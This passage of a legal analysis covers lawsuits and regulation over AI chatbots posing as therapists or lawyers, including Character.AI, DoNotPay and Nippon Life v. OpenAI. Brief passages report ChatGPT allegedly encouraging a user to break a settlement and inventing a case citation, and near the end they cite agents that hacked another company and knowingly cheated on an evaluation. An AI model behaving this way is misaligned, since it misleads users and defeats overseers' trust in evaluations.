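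Strict product liability was a harder question. The legal rule that Florida has adopted does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts also generally refuse to treat words or ideas as products. Judge Conway drew on a Florida ruling in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. That ruling treated Lyft's app as a product because the complaint was that its design had distracted the driver. She separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters said from those about the app's design, which included the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms, such as stuttering, that the company had programmed into its characters. She treated the app as a product for the design complaints, writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

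On this reasoning, a user who took bad advice from a false therapist should challenge the app's design. She could object that the company let any character use a clinical title, or that its software recommended such characters to people in distress. She would have more trouble if she objected only to the advice. The distinction is not clear-cut, as Dobson Santiago argues in *The Listener's First Amendment*, because a chatbot's design and output are often the same thing. A ban on clinical titles, for example, is a design rule that works by forbidding certain words.

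Negligence may be the simpler route. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell requiring them to protect him. Judge Conway found no authority for treating the company's control over its app like a hospital's control over a patient. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take reasonable precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risks when they released the app. The rule does not depend on professional standards, so a plaintiff need not show that she was owed the care of a real therapist.

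The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The judge also allowed a claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and another under a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for children under 16. Neither side had offered more than bare assertions about whether that law applied.

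Shazeer and De Freitas also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that they and the company were in effect the same, and Judge Conway gave her time to gather evidence for that claim before they could raise the objection again.

### Whether the false therapists misled anyone

Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute was the one that concerned professional credentials. She had to plead a deceptive act, causation and actual damages, and to describe the deception in detail because the claim resembled fraud. Her complaint identified characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" whose descriptions listed expertise in particular treatments. It also alleged that purported mental health professionals were among the characters the app recommended most often. Judge Conway held that this was enough to plead deceptive conduct.

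She then pointed out that the complaint never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences. It did allege that he thought Daenerys, his favourite *Game of Thrones* character, was real. The claim therefore survived on the ground that the characters' human manner had misled him, and the complaint identified no one who was misled by the false credentials.

Pennsylvania's case does not depend on anybody having believed the false licence. The main difference in a damages claim under a consumer statute like Florida's is that the plaintiff must connect the false licence to her own loss, which probably means showing that she believed it and acted on the belief. Her messages might show this, especially if she asked the character about its qualifications. It would have been difficult to prove in Sewell's case, because his parents had taken him to a real therapist,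 who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and the defendants could have argued that he knew the difference between that therapist and the character. Garcia might have answered that a child who already sees a therapist is more likely to take a second one seriously.

### Free speech as a defence

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared the suit to failed cases over music, films, television and video games. On that view, Sewell's mother was asking a court to restrict the public's right to receive speech.

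Judge Conway accepted the first part of the argument, that the company could assert its users' constitutional rights. She cited a case about a talking cat for the point that a chatbot has no such rights of its own. On the users' rights, she relied on decisions that had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state law barred from buying beer.

She then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech at all, and found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The defendants had compared chatbots to video-game characters without saying which shared features earned protection. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions to an AI tool. Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation, so Judge Conway was "not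 prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that it was unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

Free-speech groups thought she had asked the wrong question. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is the essence of speech, whatever technology is used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Dobson Santiago bases the argument for protection on listeners' rights, noting that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from foreign governments whose own rights were doubtful.

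The listener argument is persuasive, and courts may well accept it, but it is less clear how much that would help a company whose chatbot falsely claims to be a therapist. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that speech protection would defeat most injury claims unless the plaintiff can meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Dobson Santiago thinks that protection would only require courts to apply the ordinary rules on falsity and fault, and that it would not cover claims about a system's functional design. His view fits false credentials better. American law has long allowed states to punish fraud and misleading advertising that consist entirely of words, and "I am licensed in Pennsylvania" is a factual claim that can be false. A company would have a stronger speech defence for a character who gives unwelcome opinions about grief.

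### Two routes from the app to Google

Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, a conversational language model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in May 2023. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the startup's model and brought both founders back.

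Character Technologies had its own model, so Google was not selling a finished one to a separate company that ran the app. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to the model and to the means of running it. She offered two theories.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. In either case, the maker need not have known about the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. The alleged defect was the model's human manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

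Judge Conway found this allegation sufficient, but said Google would not have supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. She compared that situation to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied another firm's label, which did not make that firm their supplier.

Her reasoning on participation is less convincing. She distinguished a case in which the court found no substantial participation by a firm that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. It is hard to see why renting out computing power should count as participation if joint design did not. The app also needed electricity, but nobody would call the power company a participant. Garcia's claim that Google contributed the technology itself seems a much better basis for finding participation.

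The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of that wrong and substantial assistance in committing it. It is not enough that the supplier should have known. Courts have found, for example, that a bank that ignored suspicious account activity lacked actual knowledge. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, on which she said Character.AI was built. Judge Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

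At trial, Garcia would have had to show that a warning about one model in 2021 amounted to knowledge about another company's app two years later. The theory also gives developers a reason to avoid research that a careful developer ought to do, because such research became evidence against Google.

In considering whether Google had assisted Character Technologies, the judge contrasted Google with Twitter, which the Supreme Court had cleared in 2023 of aiding the terrorist group ISIS. Twitter had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs over a long period.

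Google argued in court that it was only an investor and service provider, had supplied no proprietary part of the app and had not known of any wrongdoing. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The dates would have helped Google somewhat, since the 2024 deal came about five months after Sewell's death and could not have contributed to it.

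Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, overstated the order when he told Law360 that it was historic for Google to face liability for supplying digital infrastructure. The order also depended on the alleged transfer of technology and on an unusually close relationship. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes Character.AI as something Google developed, spun out and then partly took back, a history few chatbot companies have with their supplier.

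### A supplier that only sells access

The provider behind Dr Lee, the invented cardiologist, is much less involved in its customer's product than Google allegedly was. It sells thousands of businesses the same access to a general model on standard terms. An aiding-and-abetting claim against it would very likely fail, because it gives the website only a routine service and probably doesn't know that Dr Lee exists. A complaint about the character could give it that knowledge, but it would still be providing the same service that every customer buys.

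The provider would be at greater risk of liability if its engineers had helped the website build its medical characters or trained a special version of the model to stay in role, because it would look more like a participant in the design. But the car-seat case suggests that some courts would require more than ordinary collaboration.

A provider that did none of this could still be liable on the theory that the model itself is defective. The woman who stopped her blood thinner might argue that a model is unsafe in any app if it claims medical qualifications whenever someone asks it to play a doctor. She would not need to prove that the provider knew about Dr Lee. Spotlight PA's finding that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim licences could help her show that a safer design was possible. The provider would reply that its customer chose the role and could have added a filter. Judge Conway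 did not have to resolve that kind of dispute, because Garcia had alleged much closer involvement by Google.

### The settlement and the cases since

The defendants could not appeal the order immediately unless Judge Conway certified a legal question for early review. FIRE asked her to do so, as did CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the case settled before any appeals court considered the order. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing of 7 January 2026 covered both companies and the two founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

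No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no one tested Garcia's account of what Google contributed. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid publicity, so Google's decision to join the settlement is weak evidence that it expected to lose.

Later courts have mostly not reached the questions the order left open. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed against OpenAI, but the only issue was whether a similar state case should take priority, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In July a judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over statements by Google's own AI to go ahead but postponed the new legal issues, according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by the widow of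 a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A California court ruled differently on product liability, though in a case about social media. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts the K.G.M. trial, in which the judge decided that social media platforms are not products and kept the product liability claims from the jury. The plaintiffs won on negligence anyway. If courts treat chatbots similarly, people harmed by a false therapist could still recover damages, but they would have to prove negligence.

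Claimants gained a stronger practical reason to pursue a supplier in October 2026, when Character.AI declared bankruptcy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company is in Chapter 11, in which a business reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Anyone claiming damages from it must now compete with its other creditors. Pennsylvania may lose less, because it wants an order rather than money, and government suits to enforce public-safety laws can generally continue during a bankruptcy. In January 2026, Kentucky's Attorney General sued the company, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, over harm to children. If the company cannot pay, the founders are the only other defendants in that case.

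## Software sold as a lawyer: the Federal Trade Commission and DoNotPay

By December 2026 the suits over Character.AI had produced a settlement and several early rulings, but no final order about an AI posing as a professional. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had obtained such an order almost two years earlier, against DoNotPay. Joshua Browder founded the company in 2015 to help people fight parking tickets. It later moved into divorce agreements, defamation letters, contracts and small-claims suits, and it advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer".

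Nobody could mistake DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" for a human, so it is a borderline case of a synthetic persona. DoNotPay gave it only a professional title, which led customers to expect competent legal work.

### What customers paid for

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, a standard subscription cost $36 every two months, and a small-business plan cost $49.99 a month. DoNotPay warned customers against "iffy demand letter templates" and offered them an "ironclad" letter tailored to their case. Its website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that called the robot's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site for young people's own work.

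DoNotPay asked customers for very little information. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase describing the incident. If she added details or questions at the end, it thanked her and told her how to edit her profile. It then produced a half-page letter containing her phrase, a demand for money and a warning about costly judgments. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not do so. The lawyers who reviewed chatbot transcripts for Escher and colleagues also worried that chatbots asked for too little information.

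The FTC's central allegation was that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of its legal documents and advice, and that the company had never employed or retained a lawyer to do so. According to the complaint, the service combined language-processing software, a chatbot and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that a company spokesperson told Ars Technica the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" and discontinued services.

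### Why the FTC did not need to decide whether software practised law

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A representation must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

DoNotPay represented that its software worked like a human lawyer, applying the law to a customer's own situation and helping her deal with complications such as filing deadlines. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, and it accepts that some customers will misunderstand an honest seller, as the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark do. A company in DoNotPay's position might therefore argue that nobody takes "robot lawyer" literally. But the FTC once rejected that excuse from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle",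 because the grossly exaggerated claims around the phrase led buyers to take it seriously. DoNotPay's slogan looks more like the antenna company's, since DoNotPay surrounded it with specific promises about letters, contracts and scripts to read in court.

The FTC could easily show that DoNotPay's claims were material, because it presumes that express claims matter to buyers. It reasons that a company would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. It also treats a material falsehood as likely to injure people, so it did not have to show that any customer had lost a case.

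The FTC also did not have to prove that the letters were bad. Its complaint alleged that the "human lawyer" claim was false or misleading, or that DoNotPay lacked adequate evidence for the claim when making it. The missing tests bore directly on whether DoNotPay had that evidence.

The FTC's deception case did not depend on a licence. DoNotPay's claim about its software would still have been deceptive if the company had hired a licensed lawyer to answer its telephones. A company whose program really did match a good lawyer could truthfully say so in its advertising and still break a state's ban on unauthorised practice.

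The State Bar of California, which regulates lawyers there, opened an investigation into the licensing question in November 2021. Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". In June 2023 the Bar sent the company a notice to stop, alleging unauthorised practice of law. DoNotPay answered the same day that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but the FTC found the phrase in Apple's and Google's app stores that November. The FTC recounted this history in its complaint but did not base either of its two charges on it.

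Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws and that his vote did not endorse the Bar's claim. Ferguson, who later became the agency's chairman, also doubted that the public would benefit from strictly enforcing the lawyers' monopoly against a company whose software was accurate, or one that honestly advertised a less capable product.

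His last point shows the main limit of deception law, which largely does not cover a chatbot that gives legal advice under an honest label, even if the advice is poor. But the FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose, so an honest label may not protect a useless service.

On the day Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay complaint, he dissented in the case against Rytr, whose customers could use its software to write fake reviews. The commissioners agreed to act against DoNotPay, a deployer that had made false claims about its own product, but split over whether to act against a supplier because its customers might lie.

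### What the order required

The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, which the agency may use for refunds. That equals the price of about 5,400 two-month subscriptions, which looks small for a company that reportedly had about 250,000 subscribers in June 2021. If the advertisements had persuaded a tenth of them to pay for a single term, those customers would have spent $900,000.

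DoNotPay also had to email everyone who had newly subscribed from 2021 through 2023. The prescribed message described the FTC's allegations and stated that the company could no longer advertise itself as acting like a real lawyer unless it had sufficient evidence.

The limits on future claims may matter more than the money. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that any of its online services performs like a professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence, meaning tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The order covers medical and psychological services as well as legal ones, so the company would need the same kind of evidence to claim that a chatbot performs like a therapist. It may still generate legal documents if it describes them truthfully.

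Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC for a stronger order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted DoNotPay to warn customers that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits of the service and independent audits from OpenAI, which developed the underlying AI. The FTC refused in letters it published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), arguing that the order already fitted the allegations. The order therefore placed no duties on OpenAI, which the FTC had not accused of anything. That seems right on these facts, because DoNotPay wrote the advertisements and the complaint gives no sign that OpenAI had any part in them.

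### The customers and the law firm who sued

Private plaintiffs had sued DoNotPay well before the FTC acted. Jonathan Faridian, a customer, filed a class action in March 2023 on behalf of California subscribers. His complaint, Edelson PC's *Jonathan Faridian v. DoNotPay, Inc*, alleges that the demand letters DoNotPay drafted for him came back to his home undelivered, and that one was a blank sheet with his name on it.

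Faridian relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets customers sue over business practices that other laws forbid. He could therefore use the state's ban on unauthorised practice without waiting for the Bar to enforce it. His loss was the subscription fee, which he said he would not have paid if he had known DoNotPay was not a lawyer. A fee is a small loss, but it is much easier to prove than a lost lawsuit. The two sides disclosed a settlement in principle in June 2024 but did not make the terms public, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' DoNotPay reaches settlement in suit*.

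Another customer, the plaintiff in Lee v. DoNotPay, did worse. A judge sent the case to arbitration, a private process that companies often require in their terms of service, and the plaintiff dropped it about three months later, according to LawNext's *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer* (2023). Customers have the clearest injury, but they may have already agreed not to sue in court.

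The third suit came from MillerKing, a six-lawyer Chicago firm that claimed to represent every law firm in the United States and alleged false advertising and unauthorised practice of law. In *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc.* (2023), Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint because the firm lacked standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. MillerKing had not named a client it had lost, or even one who had heard of DoNotPay.

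MillerKing argued that the court should infer harm because the firm competed directly with DoNotPay. The judge disagreed, since MillerKing's lawyers appeared in court and advised clients while DoNotPay sold automated documents online. DoNotPay's rapid growth did not prove that MillerKing had lost business. The firm also could not show that anyone had blamed it, or lawyers in general, for DoNotPay's mistakes.

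Browder overstated the ruling when he called it "an important precedent for the future of AI litigation". The judge did not decide whether DoNotPay practised law, and she later agreed in *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc* (Rosenstengel, 2023) that a dismissal for lack of standing cannot bar a plaintiff from suing again. A firm that could name a client it had lost might get further. So might a real lawyer whose name a chatbot had used, because she could point to damage to her own reputation. The insurer Nippon Life, which has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's legal advice, can at least point to its own legal bills, and regulators can sue without showing any injury to themselves.

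### The rule against impersonation

The FTC finds it hard to recover money from a company that breaks only the general ban on deception. A 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest method, as the agency explained in the Federal Register (2024). It must now usually win a case before its own administrative judge, win any appeal, and then prove in federal court that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. If a company breaks a specific trade rule, the FTC can go straight to federal court for refunds and seek civil penalties.

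A rule of this kind, on impersonation, took effect in April 2024. It forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as" a business, a government body or an officer of either, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. The rule also covers false claims of affiliation, so it might well apply if Dr Lee, the invented cardiologist, claimed a post at a named hospital. It would not apply if he claimed only to be an experienced cardiologist. It also does not cover DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claim, because the company did not pose as anyone in particular.

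On the day it published the rule, the agency proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals, "whether real or fictitious". It was mainly concerned with romance scams and callers who pretend to be a grandchild in trouble, but the definition would also include an invented doctor. That would fill a gap left by the right of publicity, which does not cover invented people. A role-play site could still argue that a character does not "falsely pose" when users come for fiction.

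The agency also proposed to cover companies that provide the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, meaning the goods or services that impostors use. An earlier draft had no knowledge requirement, and trade associations objected that it would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The 2024 version therefore applied only to suppliers with "knowledge or reason to know" that their goods or services would be used in unlawful impersonation.

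A complaint about Dr Lee would probably give his model provider actual knowledge if the provider understood that the website was deceiving patients and kept serving it. "Reason to know" is broader, and would also cover a provider that should have reached that conclusion from other facts, such as repeated abuse reports or a customer's request for help generating doctors with convincing licence numbers. That standard is easier to meet than the one for the aiding-and-abetting claim in Garcia, which required actual knowledge.

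The harder case is a provider that knows only that some of its thousands of customers are bound to misuse its model. The proposed wording could perhaps cover such a provider, which helps explain why the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to liability for what a company should have known. The more sensible reading requires the provider to know about a particular customer or use, since otherwise every telephone company would be liable for telephone fraud.

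The case law behind the proposal concerns suppliers who pass on a false statement. The Abundance Institute, a technology-policy non-profit, argued that none of the FTC's examples involved such a supplier. That is a good defence for a company that rents out office space or processes payments, but it is weaker for a model provider, because when a chatbot tells a patient that it holds a licence, the provider's own product has generated the false statement.

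The objections had some effect. In December 2024 the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", and it scheduled a January 2025 hearing only on the impersonation of individuals. In September 2026 the rule's title still mentioned only government and businesses. The agency was then seeking comments on a different extension, for online platforms whose advertising systems may promote impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). This change could affect a social network that promotes a fake doctor's advertisement, but probably not a site where users seek out a character.

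As of December 2026, neither the proposal on individuals nor the one on suppliers is in force. Model providers could still be liable under the knowledge test, which the FTC kept as a ground for supplier liability when it cancelled the Rytr settlement. The agency could pursue a provider under the general ban on deception, but without the rule's faster route to refunds and penalties.

### Complaints about therapist chatbots

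In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and state licensing boards to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, alleging unlicensed practice and deception. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an inquiry into the two services that August and sent them formal demands for information under the state's consumer-protection law.

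Deception is harder to establish against companies that host AI characters than it was against DoNotPay, which wrote its own advertisements. As with Emilie, the companies can blame the users who wrote the characters and point to their own disclaimers.

Under the FTC's 1983 letter, when a seller aims a claim at a vulnerable group, such as terminally ill people, the agency considers how the claim affects an ordinary member of that group. A regulator could therefore ask how a therapist character appears to someone in distress. A seller can also break the law by using deception to make the first contact, even if the customer learns the truth later. Listing a character in search results as a licensed therapist might be such a deception, because the user sees the label before the warning in the chat. It should not matter that many users pay nothing, since the test covers consumers' conduct regarding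 a product as well as their decisions to buy it.

Neither the coalition's complaint nor the Texas inquiry appears to have led to a penalty or a published finding on therapist characters by December 2026. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character Technologies, to supply information about their companion chatbots for a study, mainly of the effects on children and teenagers. It had not accused any of them of breaking the law.

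## Advice without a claimed licence: Nippon Life and the patients who sued OpenAI

DoNotPay got into trouble for advertising its software as a lawyer. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a lawyer or a doctor, but in 2026 an insurance company and several patients or their families accused it of practising law or medicine without a licence. They argue that ChatGPT did a professional's work, whatever it called itself. If courts accept that argument, licensing law will cover any general chatbot that answers a personal legal or medical question, with or without a persona.

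### The settled claim and the lawyer's letter

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, a subsidiary of a large Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. According to its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), the dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, whose employer had a group disability policy with the insurer. She claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

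A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because it rested on errors and omissions. He replied on 7 January 2025 that there were no such errors, she had signed a release and the case was closed for good. Dela Torre uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, the chatbot answered that he was, because he had dismissed her perspective, deflected responsibility and tried to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and carried on with ChatGPT's help.

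ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court undo a judgment for reasons such as fraud or newly discovered evidence. The motion argued that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards. The judge denied it on 13 February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". In that case alone she filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements.

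By then she had begun a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Over the next year she filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers there, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept disputed claims as established fact. One motion demanded medical proof that Nippon's lawyer had really been hurt in an accident, and other filings accused him of forgery. Another filing cited a decision, Carr v. Gateway, that Nippon could not find at the reference given. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same reference and summarised the supposed ruling, which is good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT. For most of the other papers, Nippon infers ChatGPT's role from their layout and phrasing, although Dela Torre has openly described ChatGPT as a tool for people who represent themselves.

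Nippon puts its losses at about $300,000, largely legal fees. It wants OpenAI to pay that sum and $10 million in punitive damages.

### A suit by the other side

Dela Torre is not a party to the Chicago case, and she has shown no sign of blaming ChatGPT. Nippon paid for lawyers to answer her filings, but it is unlikely to recover the money from her because she has told the court she is impoverished. One paragraph of Nippon's complaint refers to "this Counterclaim", which suggests that its lawyers had already drafted similar claims against her. OpenAI can pay, and an order against it would affect every other litigant who uses ChatGPT.

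It is odd, though, for Nippon to use a licensing law this way. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court saw the licensing rule as protecting the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon is the opponent of Dela Torre, who received the legal help, and the first order it requests would stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre any more.

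Nippon could reply that licensing also protects everyone else in the courtroom. A lawyer who filed dozens of pointless motions would risk discipline, and that threat saves opponents a lot of money. This is a fair point, but the insurer's injury would still be a by-product of the one the statute was written to prevent.

### What Nippon has to prove

One of the complaint's three counts is tortious interference with a contract, which means wrongly causing someone to break an agreement. Nippon must show that it had a valid contract, that OpenAI knew of it and intentionally induced a breach without justification, that this caused the breach, and that Nippon lost money. Dela Torre had described the settlement to ChatGPT, and Nippon treats what she typed as OpenAI's knowledge. As a motive, Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and that the chatbot encouraged her to break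 the agreement so that she would keep using it.

Inducement is the weak point in Nippon's claim. On 3 January 2025, four days before she uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT, Dela Torre told him that she wanted to challenge the settlement, so she already had the idea when ChatGPT helped her act on it. Nippon's best answer is that she might have given up if the chatbot had told her that her lawyer was right. Under the legal summary that Nippon cites, persuasion can be enough, so its case on this count depends more on the remark about gaslighting than on the legal drafting.

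Nippon's abuse of process count alleges that Dela Torre used court procedure to get revenge, a purpose it was not meant to serve. Nippon does not claim that OpenAI shared her motive, only that the company aided and abetted her. A helper normally has to know about the wrong, which was also the difficulty Garcia faced with Google. To show knowledge, Nippon points to OpenAI's automated monitoring and human reviewers. But these look for harmful or prohibited content, and a Rule 60(b) motion seems unlikely to have been flagged.

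The third count is unlicensed practice of law, and the facts fit it best. The Illinois Supreme Court has defined legal practice to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. Drafting Dela Torre's motion easily falls within that definition if a person does it for someone else. The statute Nippon relies on prohibits both practising law without a licence and holding oneself out as a lawyer, and the insurer has pleaded practice. It alleges that ChatGPT passed the bar exam with a score of 297 and is not admitted to practise anywhere, but does not allege that the chatbot said it was a lawyer.

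### The statute Nippon left out

Illinois has two laws against the unauthorised practice of law. Nippon chose the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence from the state's Supreme Court. It did not plead the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company accused of advising customers through a chatbot.

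Nippon's choice to sue under the Attorney Act rather than the 1917 Act has made OpenAI's defence easier. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is not a person, and Nippon has to persuade the judge that OpenAI practises law through its software. Pennsylvania must make a similar argument about Emilie. Under the 1917 Act, whether ChatGPT is a person would matter much less, because OpenAI is clearly a corporation. The dispute would be about whether a company that supplies a chatbot is supplying legal services or only a tool that customers use to help themselves.

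The Attorney Act has another drawback for a plaintiff who wants money. The passage quoted in the complaint makes a violator guilty of contempt of court, an offence against the court itself, and does not mention compensation for the other side. The matching remedies are a declaration that OpenAI broke the law and an order to stop practising law in Illinois. Nippon may therefore be least likely to recover its legal costs through its strongest claim.

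### Whether the user is to blame

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), the company said Nippon should direct its complaint at individuals who misuse ChatGPT. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes more of the motion, in which OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judges in her cases to decide whether her arguments had merit. OpenAI added that users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice.

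Much of this is persuasive on the first two counts. Dela Torre chose to reopen the dispute, she filed every paper, and any desire for revenge was hers. Courts can also penalise litigants like her. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a Missouri appeals court that ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal with invented cases, and a Michigan litigant who was fined $2,900. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, spared a self-represented litigant a penalty but wrote that people who represent themselves should still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy.

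The argument about user agreements is weaker here than in a patient's case. Dela Torre accepted OpenAI's terms, but Nippon never did, and a warning to her not to rely on ChatGPT did not protect the company that had to answer her motions.

Dela Torre's right to represent herself is no defence to the third count either. It means she was not practising law illegally, but it does not extend to whoever helps her. Kalish points out that the case would be "open-and-shut" if a friend without a licence had given her the same advice. The Quicken Family Lawyer ruling showed that software is not automatically exempt.

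OpenAI answers that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" and only predicts suitable sequences of words. In the same motion, it calls ChatGPT a useful aid that "advances access to justice". Kalish accuses the company of wanting it both ways. The two claims are not strictly inconsistent, since a book of legal forms has no knowledge and still helps people. But ChatGPT allegedly read a customer's account of a blank signature page and chose the part of Rule 60(b) that seemed to suit it. A form book can't do that, and it is work people pay lawyers for.

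In its reply, the insurer argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew of Dela Torre's conversations through its monitoring. The insurer also cites research in which legal scholars found that AI agents show behaviour courts usually treat as signs of intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI responds that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

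Nippon later drew the judge's attention to OpenAI's own report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" and as knowingly cheating on an evaluation. This description makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its technology can never know or intend anything. But it is poor evidence about Dela Torre's exchanges, which consisted of typing questions into a chat window and getting replies. A judge could reject OpenAI's broad claim about language models and still find that Nippon has not alleged enough about the one Dela Torre used.

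The motion was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### Where information becomes practice

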